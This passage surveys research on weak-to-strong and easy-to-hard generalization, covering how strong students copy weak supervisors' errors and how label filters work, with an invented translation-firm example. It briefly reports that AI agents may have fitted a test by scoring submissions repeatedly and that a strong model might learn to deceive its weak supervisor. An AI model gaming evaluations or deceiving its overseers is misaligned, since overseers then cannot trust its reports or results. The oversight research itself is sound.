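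For the second measure, GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier, and the researchers turned these judgments into Elo ratings. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions did very well. The ratings agreed with human difficulty levels on a set of competition mathematics problems, but on some language tasks they correlated little with how hard the questions were for smaller models. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, although the extra context can make a question easier for a small model. Noise in the ratings would make the results look better than they are. If the ratings were completely random, the "easiest 30%" would be a random sample of the whole dataset, and there would be no difficulty shift to overcome. Burns and colleagues mention this possibility.

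With easy data, models lost anywhere from almost none to all of the benefit of training, depending on the task, the measure of difficulty and the test set. Together with the results for weak labels, this is slight evidence that the two problems are correlated. Large students did fairly well on language questions with either weak labels or easy data, but both gave disappointing results on chess, where some models did no better than zero-shot. However, this compares only two kinds of task, with difficulty measured in different ways, and there was no easy-data experiment for reward modeling. The pattern could easily be a coincidence, or it could come from the pretraining data, which may have prepared the models better for one kind of task than for the other.

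### Training on the most confident weak labels

Burns and colleagues came closest to combining the two problems in an experiment they list among methods that mostly didn't work. They trained students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor was most confident. The supervisor was usually more accurate when it was more confident, so the labels on these examples were cleaner than the rest. The examples were probably also easier, at least for the supervisor. For both language questions and chess, the filter helped when the weak labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, and stopped helping when their accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

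The filter discards 80% to 95% of the data, which might be enough to explain this result. The result could also reflect a trade-off between the two problems, in which the student gains from cleaner labels and loses from easier examples. The gain would be larger than the loss when the labels are nearly useless, but the loss would offset the gain when the labels are decent.

For yes-or-no labels with random errors, a dataset's usefulness grows roughly with N(2q − 1)², where N is the number of labels and q is the share that are correct. At q = 0.5, the labels are coin flips and the usefulness is zero. If the filter keeps a tenth of the data, matching the full set's usefulness requires the kept labels' accuracy to be about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as far above 50%. If the original labels are 60% accurate, the kept tenth must be about 82% accurate, which a well-calibrated supervisor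 might achieve. If the original labels are 70% accurate, the kept tenth would have to be 113% accurate, which is impossible. If the filter keeps a fifth, the required accuracy is 72% in the first case and 95% in the second, and it passes 100% before the original labels reach 75%.

By this rule, the filter should stop helping at roughly the accuracy where it did stop, even with no shift in difficulty. The rule is crude, because a weak model's errors are not random and a pretrained model may need so few examples that losing most of them hardly matters. Still, the experiment changed label quality, difficulty and quantity at once. Separating the effect of losing data from that of losing hard examples would require a comparison with an equally small sample of unfiltered weak labels. Later filters, such as the one in *Trust Functions* (2026), learn when to trust the weak labels instead of relying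 on a fixed cutoff.

### Errors the student can copy

In the odds calculation for the translator and the simulator, predictable errors were evidence for the simulator, but random errors were not. Burns and colleagues tested something very similar by holding label accuracy fixed and changing which labels were wrong.

In the simplest version, both supervisor and student were linear classifiers whose input was the internal activations of a medium-sized model as it processed science questions. The supervisor could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers in those activations, while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, errors included. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers instead trained it on correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate exactly,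 the student became much more accurate than its labels.

They also mixed the two kinds of error by taking labels from the supervisor with 300 features and flipping up to 10% of them at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips, but did not exceed it. Similarly, if the owner's model can represent all of her habits, it should learn those habits, including *actualmente*, but not her slips. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a theory of which of a supervisor's errors a student corrects, based on what the strong model can learn and the weak model cannot.

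Burns and colleagues trained full language models on six sets of labels, all with the same number of errors. One set came from a real weak supervisor. In the others, the errors fell on random questions, the longest questions, the shortest questions, those where a correctly trained strong model was least sure, or those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied greatly between the sets. When the errors fell on the longest questions, a pattern that is very easy to learn, students quickly began to reproduce them. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. Real weak labels fell in between, with students first improving and then learning the supervisor's mistakes.

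In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt giving the weak supervisor's opinion of the answer and asking what the model thought. The student could then match its training labels perfectly by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though a few datasets still showed real improvement over the supervisor.

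This is strong evidence for half of the shared-cause claim. Making "what the supervisor would say" easy to represent was enough to eliminate nearly all weak-to-strong generalization. It also made the best remedy ineffective, presumably because the student's early guesses now matched the supervisor's. The other half concerns easy data, and the matching experiment is missing. One could train a model on correctly labeled easy questions, with the owner's opinion in every prompt. Her opinion would always be right on these questions, so following it would earn the same reward as answering truthfully. If the model then followed her opinion on hard questions, the same concept would have undermined both kinds of generalization.

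### How salient the truth was

Burns and colleagues also looked for the correct answers inside the student. They used a *linear probe*, the simple classifier of frozen activations that they propose as a test of salience. On a selection of the language datasets, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, fitted with correct labels | 72% |
| Train the model on weak labels, then fit a probe with correct labels | 78% |
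| Train the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Training on the supervisor's flawed labels closed six points of the ten-point gap between the first method and the last. The probe on the weakly trained model was noticeably more accurate than that model's own answers. So the training made the truth easier to find inside the model, but its answers still reflected some of the supervisor's errors. On these tasks at least, students fell short of the ceiling partly because of which concept they used to answer, not only because they lacked the right one.

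This is little immediate help to the owner, since she would need correct labels to fit the probe. The comparison also covers only the truth, and not the supervisor's opinion. Finding out which was more salient would require fitting a second probe to predict the weak supervisor's answers, particularly its errors, and seeing which probe did better. Another sign that the truth was salient is that the largest models, given five correctly answered examples in the prompt and no further training, did about as well on many of the tasks as models trained on the full set of correct labels.

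### Why larger students copied less

A student that was always correct would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Suppose the owner marks 70% of translations correctly and her model agrees with her on 80% of them. At most 70 points of that agreement can come from translations she marks correctly. At least 10 must come from the 30% she marks incorrectly, so the model shares at least a third of her errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task.

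Students also copied more of the supervisor's mistakes as training went on. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy often rose and then began to fall within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have improved PGR by about 5 points on reward modeling and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that moment requires correct labels. With the confidence loss, students copied fewer mistakes, and their accuracy fell less when they trained too long. A later theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against training the strong model for too long on weak labels.

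Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it trains on. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller pretrained model, at least from limited data. They cite earlier work in which networks failed to match another network's predictions despite being large enough to do so. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with openly available models, describes the same idea in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed way of labeling than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. A larger student presumably has an even higher prior on the truth, and little in its pretraining has shown it how a small GPT model labels data.

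It is unclear how much this shows about copying, because a student that disagrees with a wrong label on a yes-or-no question is right. Lower agreement on the supervisor's mistakes is therefore the same as higher accuracy on those questions, and larger students may have been more accurate because they were better at the task, regardless of how well they could imitate. Chess is more informative, because a student can disagree with a wrong move and still be wrong. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often there too, but PGR fell as students grew, meaning they recovered a smaller share of the gap, so something besides imitation was probably limiting their performance.

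General-purpose ways of discouraging imitation did not help either. Burns and colleagues tried penalizing large weights more strongly, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, restricting how much training could change the model, and adding random noise to the weak labels. The students then reproduced the supervisor's answers less well, especially early on, but ended up no more accurate. These were quick trials without careful tuning. Theorists have since proposed several explanations of what stops a student from copying everything. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups them as greater capacity, heavier or different regularization, and stopping before the student has absorbed the supervisor's errors.

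Burns and colleagues did not expect the students' difficulty with imitation to last. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because so much of their training data comes from people. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting small language models. A small supervisor's opinion was therefore much less salient than a human's might be, so the PGRs may be too high. Many learners before the owner have misread *actualmente* in writing, and her model's training data probably includes many of their mistakes.

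Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give a different reason for caution. They measured how similar two models are by the overlap in their answers, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak labels on the tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. They also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. That trend comes from comparing strong models with one another, so it provides little direct evidence about a strong student and a much weaker supervisor. It would matter most for a plan like bootstrapping, where each supervisor is only slightly weaker than its student and the two may share most of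 their blind spots. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) is about choosing supervisors for the errors a student would inherit, and not just for their accuracy.

### Later replications

EleutherAI used a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with eight billion on 25 datasets, including those of Burns and colleagues. Every model was nearly perfect on four of the datasets, so there was no gap to recover. The student outperformed its supervisor on all of the other 21, so the basic finding does not depend on OpenAI's models.

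The confidence loss did less well. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but neither the average improvement (p = 0.135) nor the result of a rank-based test (p = 0.079) was statistically significant. Given the number of wins, such weak results mean that it tended to lose by larger margins than it won by. This is consistent with OpenAI's results, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models are in the size range where Burns and colleagues also found little effect. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement from the same loss.

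EleutherAI also tried three ways to make more use of what the student already represented. It had students relabel their own training data and then trained fresh copies on the new labels. It replaced the weak labels with a probe's labels. It also removed the 10% of examples on which a probe of the student's activations disagreed most with the weak labels. None of these reliably beat plain training on weak labels. The last method is a useful comparison for OpenAI's confidence filter because it kept about 90% of the data, so its failure must have some cause other than lost data. Perhaps the probe was often wrong, or the examples it rejected were hard ones worth keeping.

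The results varied so much between datasets that EleutherAI stressed the need for trustworthy labels to check against. Even if the owner's model has learned to translate contracts better than she can, she needs a source more reliable than her own judgment to find that out.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the task with the worst results in 2023, predicting which chatbot response people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on confident weak labels, with a small Qwen model supervising a Qwen model of four billion parameters. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem and within five days found a method that reached 0.97. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of that gain may come from fitting the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment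 Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports a fairer test, in which the best method was applied to new kinds of problem and scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code.

Several of the successful methods, like the confidence loss, weigh the weak label against the strong model's own predictions. One estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using the supervisor's confidence and how strongly the untrained strong model favors either answer. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too slight to correct the labels, though Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped. A second method, which relied heavily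 on the strong model's zero-shot answers, improved results on mathematics but worsened them on code, where those answers were much poorer.

The code test also included a difficulty shift, since the training problems ran from easy to medium and part of the test used problems from medium-hard to very hard. The ceiling model was also trained only on the easier problems, so the PGR of 0.47 measures how much performance a model with only easy data loses from weak labels. To find out whether that loss would be smaller with training data of every difficulty, Wen and colleagues would have needed to train the same pair of models on the harder problems as well.

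## Training on clean easy labels or on trusted weak labels

The import-firm owner makes most of her mistakes on contracts, so she could make her labels cleaner by leaving the contracts unmarked. She could also mark everything and look for a way to tell which marks to trust, but discarding the rest would tend to remove contracts too. Either way, her model would train on cleaner labels but face a larger difficulty shift.

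### Easy questions with correct labels

Hase and colleagues mostly used Llama 2 70B, an open Meta model that is now several generations old, for their 2024 experiments on easy training data. They put eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, fitted a linear classifier to its activations, or trained a small set of added weights on 160 examples. Besides the human measures of hardness, they used a measure based on how poorly smaller models predicted the answer, to imitate a supervisor who cannot label examples that a stronger model can.

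With solved examples in the prompt, the supervision gap recovered (SGR) on hard test questions was:

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics subjects) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
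| GSM8K (math word problems) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

The main result was an SGR of 70% to 100%, but only the ARC figure is precise. On StrategyQA, the interval includes zero, so easy examples may not have helped at all. When the gain from hard training data is small, a little noise changes SGR a lot. The intervals were narrower when the test included questions of every difficulty, and SGR then ranged from 87% to 100%.

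The examples might only have shown the model how to format an answer. To check, Hase and colleagues wrote prompts in the same format with trivial questions, such as which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the whole explanation. They suggest that easy examples lead the model to answer from a representation of truth that it uses for both easy and hard questions. A model that did this would be a direct translator, though accuracy alone is not enough to confirm this.

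They also tested something close to the owner's choice by training a linear classifier on either high-school or college questions from MMLU, with the college questions mislabeled at twice the rate. Training on high-school questions gave better results on college questions once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong. These error rates are realistic, since experts get about 90% of MMLU questions right and at most 72% on a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

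The rule of thumb for yes-or-no labels, N(2*q* − 1)², gives a rough idea of why easy data worked better. By that rule, 160 labels with 10% errors are worth about 102 correct ones, and 160 labels with 20% errors are worth about 58. MMLU questions have four options, so these numbers are approximate, but the easy dataset probably held nearly twice as much usable information. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label and compared datasets of equal cost, easy data again outperformed hard data more often than not.

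The experimenters chose the error rates in the noise test, so the result applies to an owner who makes more random mistakes on contracts than on emails. She can't use it to predict what happens if her errors follow a rule that the model can learn.

### Difficulty measured by what models get wrong

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They ranked questions using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students at the same time. Their students were language models, between 4,354 and 5,870 for each dataset, whose answers were already public on a website called the Open LLM Leaderboard. The version of the theory they used gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

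P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If its ability is two units above the difficulty, it has an 88% chance. The rankings hardly changed when the researchers used only a quarter of the models, and newer models that had played no part in the ranking also did worse on the questions it rated harder.

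They ranked the questions in each of six datasets by difficulty and split them into ten equal bins. The datasets covered school science, math word problems, competition mathematics, expert-level multiple choice, reasoning puzzles and long stories such as murder mysteries. They trained a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine, then repeated this for every bin with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

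Models improved most on questions close in difficulty to the ones they trained on. The gains shrank as the gap widened, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, the expert-level dataset, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but performance dropped off quickly in the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either, and on the reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at the easy questions.

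The results also varied by dataset. On ARC, training on any bin had almost no effect. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well between difficulty levels, while the Llama models mostly did not.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues point first to how difficulty is measured. Most correlations between their rankings and human measures, such as school grade and expert ratings, were weak. The highest they report was 0.56, with answer length in competition mathematics. For example, one third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It ranked in the hardest tenth, and two models with about 70 billion parameters or more got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about dams ranked in the easiest tenth.

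A test set that people consider hard therefore contains many questions that are easy for models, and an "easy" training set contains some that are hard for them. For the models Hase and colleagues tested, the difference in difficulty between high school and college questions may have been much smaller than the grade levels suggest.

The two groups also trained their models differently. Hase and colleagues used Llama 2 70B, which had no instruction training and so had a lot to gain from a few examples. On GSM8K it solved 5% of all problems without examples and 56% with eight. Kordi and colleagues used models that already followed instructions, so easy data had less ability to draw out. They then adjusted every weight in five passes through the data, which on MMLU-Pro means several hundred updates. When Hase and colleagues adjusted weights, they generally made about a dozen updates. Longer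 training gives a model more opportunity to specialize in the questions it sees and to lose some of its earlier abilities. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions that come with the MATH dataset made all of Kordi and colleagues' models worse, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones that models had written.

SGR measures easy training against hard training, but Kordi and colleagues compare each trained model only with the untrained one. They also leave out tests on the training bin because the model has already seen those questions. If training on nearby hard bins doesn't help either, as on ARC, there is no gain for easy data to recover, so a zero gain from easy data is not evidence against easy-to-hard generalization.

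The two studies mostly agree about the size of the gap. When Hase and colleagues tested models on college questions, SGR was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones. Researchers can detect such a decline with three or ten difficulty levels, but not with two.

A smaller result also supports training on a range of difficulties. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's predictions for the same text. It reports that students trained only on grade-school problems or only on very hard ones generally did worse than students trained on a varied mixture. The mixture came from a different dataset, so it may have differed in more than difficulty.

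Difficulty for humans determines which translations the owner can mark, and difficulty for the model determines how much its performance suffers if it trains only on those. If the two are nearly unrelated, her emails will include some sentences that are hard for her model, and leaving out the contracts may do little harm. The situation is worse when the supervisor is a small language model. The questions it labels correctly are probably easy for most language models, so selecting its correct labels creates the kind of gap that Kordi and colleagues found harmful.

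### A network that learns which labels to trust

Difficulty is only a rough guide to errors, since a supervisor gets some hard items right and some easy ones wrong. OpenAI's 2023 filter instead kept the labels about which the supervisor was most confident, and it helped only when the labels were very bad. In *Trust Functions*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University replaced that confidence with a small neural network that reads the supervisor's activations. The procedure has four steps:

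1. The weak model answers questions from a *source* dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the weak model's last-layer activations at the end of each answer and train the small network to predict the mark from them. Its output is a trust score between 0 and 1.
3. The weak model labels a different *target* dataset, and the network scores each label.
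4. The strong student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

The multiple-choice test used MMLU as the source and five other datasets as targets. The mathematics test used MATH as the source and Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, as the target. The student models then trained by reinforcement learning on the selected problems, with a reward for matching the weak label, and were evaluated on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. A third test used a network trained on GSM8K to select labels on MATH.

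| Weak supervisor and student | Test | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B to 13B | Multiple choice | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Multiple choice | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 4B | AIME | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | AIME | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
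| Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

All the trained students in a given row used the same number of examples, so the loss of data that made OpenAI's filtering result hard to interpret cannot explain these differences. The researchers chose that number by counting the questions the weak model had answered correctly, a count the owner could only estimate.

The researchers measure *recovery*, which is a method's gain over the untrained student as a share of the gain from training on correct labels. Filtering raised recovery from 12% to 96% for the OLMo student, but only from 84% to 91% for the larger Qwen student in the AIME test, because the unfiltered labels already worked well there. Like SGR, recovery starts from the untrained student, so it is not comparable with performance gap recovered (PGR). For example, the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model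 would already have a PGR of 78% on multiple choice.

Earlier researchers had found that Qwen models can get better at mathematics even when trained on meaningless rewards, which makes the AIME results hard to interpret. Llama models are much less prone to this, so the Llama student is a useful check. Training it on unfiltered weak labels left it worse than no training, while training it on the 500 most trusted labels gave 92% recovery.

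### How clean the trusted labels were

On the multiple-choice datasets, an average of 98% of the labels the filter kept from the Qwen supervisor were correct, compared with 93% from the OLMo supervisor. For the Qwen supervisor, the network scored a random correct label above a random wrong one 92% of the time on average, compared with 50% for chance and 82% for networks trained and tested on the same dataset.

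The researchers attribute this surprising advantage to MMLU's size, about 100,000 labeled examples. It could also come from overlap between datasets, because MMLU's auxiliary training set includes questions from older collections, including ARC and OpenBookQA. The network's ranking scores were nearly perfect on those two, compared with 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. If the network had already seen some of the questions with their answers, the average overstates how well trust transfers to new ones.

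On Omni-MATH, a harder test of transfer, only 69% of the labels that the filter kept from the smallest Qwen supervisor were correct. The table divides these labels by difficulty to show where the errors were. Its last column combines the results of an automatic answer checker with a model's judgments of the answers that the checker rejected.

| Difficulty rating | Problems available | Problems kept | Kept labels that were correct |
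|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

The filter rejected most hard problems. Those rated 4 or above made up two thirds of the pool but only an eighth of what it kept. Yet the supervisor had solved only about ten of the 51 hard problems that remained. With larger supervisors, more than half of the trusted labels on these problems were still wrong. The filter network was trained on MATH, which is easier, so it also had to generalize from easier to harder problems. It was least accurate at judging the supervisor's labels on the problems where the student most needed help.

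Performance fell even further when the form of the task changed. A network that had learned from chess puzzles scored 0.56 at ranking multiple-choice labels, which is close to chance. Similarly, if the owner's model learned to recognize her good marks from short emails, it might not recognize them when she rewrites whole contracts.

The researchers also describe a way to choose the cutoff with a limit on errors. It requires a sample of checked target labels, 3,000 in their chess example. For each possible cutoff, they calculate the share of wrong labels in the sample and add a margin for chance, then pick the least strict cutoff whose total is at most 10%. This kept 16% of the puzzles, and the actual error rate stayed below 10%. With a stricter calculation that accounts for trying many cutoffs, they found none that could guarantee the limit. Even a valid guarantee would cover only the average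 error rate, and labels with few errors overall can still be mostly wrong on the hardest problems.

### Cleaner labels on easier puzzles

The chess experiments in *Trust Functions* show more directly how difficulty and label quality interact. The network tended to select labels on puzzles with lower Lichess ratings, so the student received something like an easy-first curriculum, although the network was not set up to select easy puzzles. To separate the effect of easier puzzles from that of better labels, the researchers used a control sample with the same mix of ratings but no selection for trust.

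| Student | Random puzzles | Easier puzzles, no trust filter | Trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

Most of the smallest student's improvement came from the easier puzzles. Easier puzzles slightly hurt the two largest students, but better-chosen labels more than made up for this. If this pattern holds generally, choosing easy examples hurts more as the student gets stronger, while clean labels still help.

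The researchers also trained students on the trusted puzzles with correct labels instead of weak ones. Together with their other results, this nearly completes the two-by-two design, with "chosen by the filter" in place of "easy". The last column gives the additive interaction, which is positive when the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

| Student | Correct labels, ordinary puzzles | Correct labels, chosen puzzles | Weak labels, ordinary puzzles | Weak labels, chosen puzzles | Interaction |
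|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 23.0% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 25.4% | +1.5 |
| 4B | 36.3% | 35.3% | 27.0% | 35.4% | +9.4 |
| 8B | 37.0% | 36.2% | 33.7% | 38.0% | +5.1 |
| 14B | 39.9% | 43.6% | 38.1% | 44.1% | +2.3 |

All four interactions are positive. For the 4-billion-parameter student, weak labels lowered the score by 9.3 points with ordinary puzzles and did not lower it with the chosen ones. The same effect appeared in the invented example, where leaving out the owner's contracts also left out most of her bad marks. The smaller interactions could be noise. Doubling the number of correctly labeled puzzles from 25,000 to 50,000 lowered the same student's score by more than two points, which suggests that individual training runs vary by about that much.

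The positive sign is also almost inevitable. The filter selected labels that were 95% correct, so replacing them with the official answers changed only one in twenty. Some of those replacements may even have been harmful, since a chess engine often rated the weak model's "wrong" move higher than the official answer. Because the selection removed most errors, the table doesn't show what happens when easy examples contain as many errors as hard ones.

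Two other features make the chess results look better than they otherwise might. Untrained students scored zero, often because they failed to write a valid move, so part of what they learned from every training set was the format. The scores are also averages over the test puzzles, which could hide a lack of improvement on the hardest ones, as happened in OpenAI's chess experiment. The AIME results are better evidence of improvement on hard problems. Students trained mostly on the easiest problems in Omni-MATH still recovered about 90% of the benefit of correct labels on AIME, which is a hard test.

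Filtering also helped when it was repeated along a chain of Qwen models, with each student supervising the next larger one. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 48.2% at the end of this chain, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model and 39.1% when the chain was run without filtering. The gain from small steps that OpenAI saw on chess therefore seems to depend a good deal on which labels each student passes on. With the OLMo models, however, filtering fell far short of correct labels. The largest student scored 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

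### Using the student's own answers

Discarding a doubtful label also discards the question. Two other methods keep the question and ask the student for the answer.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier inside the strong model to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly. The classifier learned from ARC, where the researchers could check the strong model's answers. On a new dataset, if the predicted chance was above 80%, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, slightly adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. With a Qwen supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, PGR was:

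| Dataset | Weak labels only | Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 45% | 64% | 71% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 21% | 30% | 45% |

As the middle column shows, most of the improvement on two of the three datasets came from training the same model on the ARC classification task, without using its scores. Some of the benefit may therefore come from extra training on reliable labels, so the method is partly a test of adding clean data from another source. Choosing between the student's answer and the supervisor's added another 7 to 15 points.

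The classifier transferred well to some tasks and badly to others. After training on ARC, it scored 0.89 at ranking SciQ questions but only 0.64 on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. On GSM8K it scored 0.48, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on GSM8K itself. Lang and colleagues consider the overall transfer decent, which is true for reading and science questions, but the worst results were on the two datasets that were hardest for the strong model. GSM8K also differs from ARC in subject and format, so difficulty may not be the only reason. The risk for the owner is that a classifier trained on emails won't reliably detect whether her model understands a contract.

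In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) have the weak model answer each question ten times and keep the questions where the same answer comes up often enough. They train the strong model on those answers. The trained model then answers each discarded question ten times, and they apply the same kind of filter to its answers. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets of filtered answers.

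They tried this with 7- and 8-billion-parameter supervisors and students of about 70 billion, from the Llama 3 and DeepSeek families:

| Models and test | PGR with all weak labels | With consistent labels only | After returning to discarded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 7% | 99% | 120.5% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 66% | 120% | 127% |

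A PGR above 100% means the student did better than the same model trained on correct answers. That ceiling may have been too low, because a weak chatbot's fully worked solutions can be better training text than the terse ones in a dataset. The percentages are also sensitive to small differences in test results. In the last row, the difference between 120% and 127% is three problems out of 500. On a larger test of 5,000 problems, the best results were about 99% and 111%, so returning to the discarded questions still appeared to help.

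Shi and colleagues also found drawbacks to strict filtering. As they raised the consistency threshold on MATH, a larger share of the labels was correct, but the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 11% to 4%. The student's accuracy improved at first and then declined. A very strict filter may also remove *overlap points*, examples that contain both a pattern the supervisor can use and one only the student can use. Stricter filtering also left fewer examples, which could partly explain the decline.

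The second stage provides a better test, because the researchers could add back the discarded questions with or without filtering the new answers. On GSM8K, the hard questions helped only when their labels were reasonably clean. Adding the filtered answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while adding all of them left it unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.2 points, even though the student then had more data and more of the hard questions.

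This suggests that when a supervisor's errors are concentrated in hard examples, keeping only the easy examples reduces the damage from those errors, so the two problems partly offset each other. The odds calculation for the translator and the simulator predicts this if the prior favors the translator, but so does a simple account in which bad labels are just noise. The filtering results therefore do not show whether weak labels and easy data cause failure through the same mechanism.

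### Errors that look trustworthy

A filter can only remove errors that leave some sign. When the owner slips, she might notice that she was tired, or give a different mark the next day. But when she misreads *actualmente* as "actually", she feels sure every time. If asked to mark the sentence ten times, she would give the same wrong mark each time, so a consistency filter would keep it.

Suppose she makes 1,000 marks, including 100 slips and 10 misreadings of *actualmente*. A filter keeps 500 marks and removes 90 of the slips but none of the misreadings. Her labels go from 89% to 96% correct, but the share with the regular error doubles from 1% to 2%. The dataset still contains 10 regular errors, so in the odds calculation it supports the simulator as strongly as before.

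The trust network has a better chance of catching such an error, because it learns from marks on the supervisor's answers instead of relying on the supervisor's certainty. If the source data contains *actualmente* with the correct translation, the network might learn to distrust the activations that go with the misreading. But this requires source labels without the same mistake. If the owner marked the source data herself, the network would learn to predict which translations she would accept, whether or not they were correct. The method also requires access to the supervisor's activations, which we can read if the supervisor is a small language model but not if it is the owner.

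The student's confidence is useful here because it can differ from the supervisor's. A model that is good at Spanish could assign high confidence to "currently" as the meaning of *actualmente* and override the owner. This works only if the model's confidence is still reliable on the new task and its confident answer doesn't copy a common human mistake. Lang and colleagues also mention that a strong model might learn to deceive its weak supervisor, which might make a classifier inside that model unreliable. The two-stage method is more exposed to simple copying. If the student has learned the misreading from the owner's emails, it may apply it consistently to the contracts, and the second filter would accept those labels too.

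An experimenter could measure this by planting a regular error in the weak labels while keeping their overall accuracy fixed, much as OpenAI did when it put the errors on the longest questions. The experimenter would then count how many planted errors each filter keeps and check whether the student repeats them on harder questions. A professional translator could similarly check a sample of the marks the owner is most sure of, including some from contracts.

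## Supervisors trained only on easy problems

Filters deal with wrong labels after the supervisor has made them, but some of those errors can come from the supervisor's own training. The import-firm owner learned Spanish from short, simple texts in evening classes, and now she has to mark contracts. If what she learned does not carry over to contracts, she has failed at easy-to-hard generalization, and her model learns from the wrong labels that result.

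The causal chain has four steps:

1. A supervisor trains on easy items with correct labels.
2. It labels hard items and gets many of them wrong.
3. A stronger student trains on those hard items with the supervisor's labels.
4. The student copies some of the errors.

The student faces no difficulty shift, because it trains and will work on hard items. The supervisor faced that shift, and its effect reaches the student as label error. So one failure causes the other, rather than both having the same cause. Across tasks, the two failures would be correlated. Making "what the supervisor would say" less salient to the student would weaken the fourth step but not affect the second.

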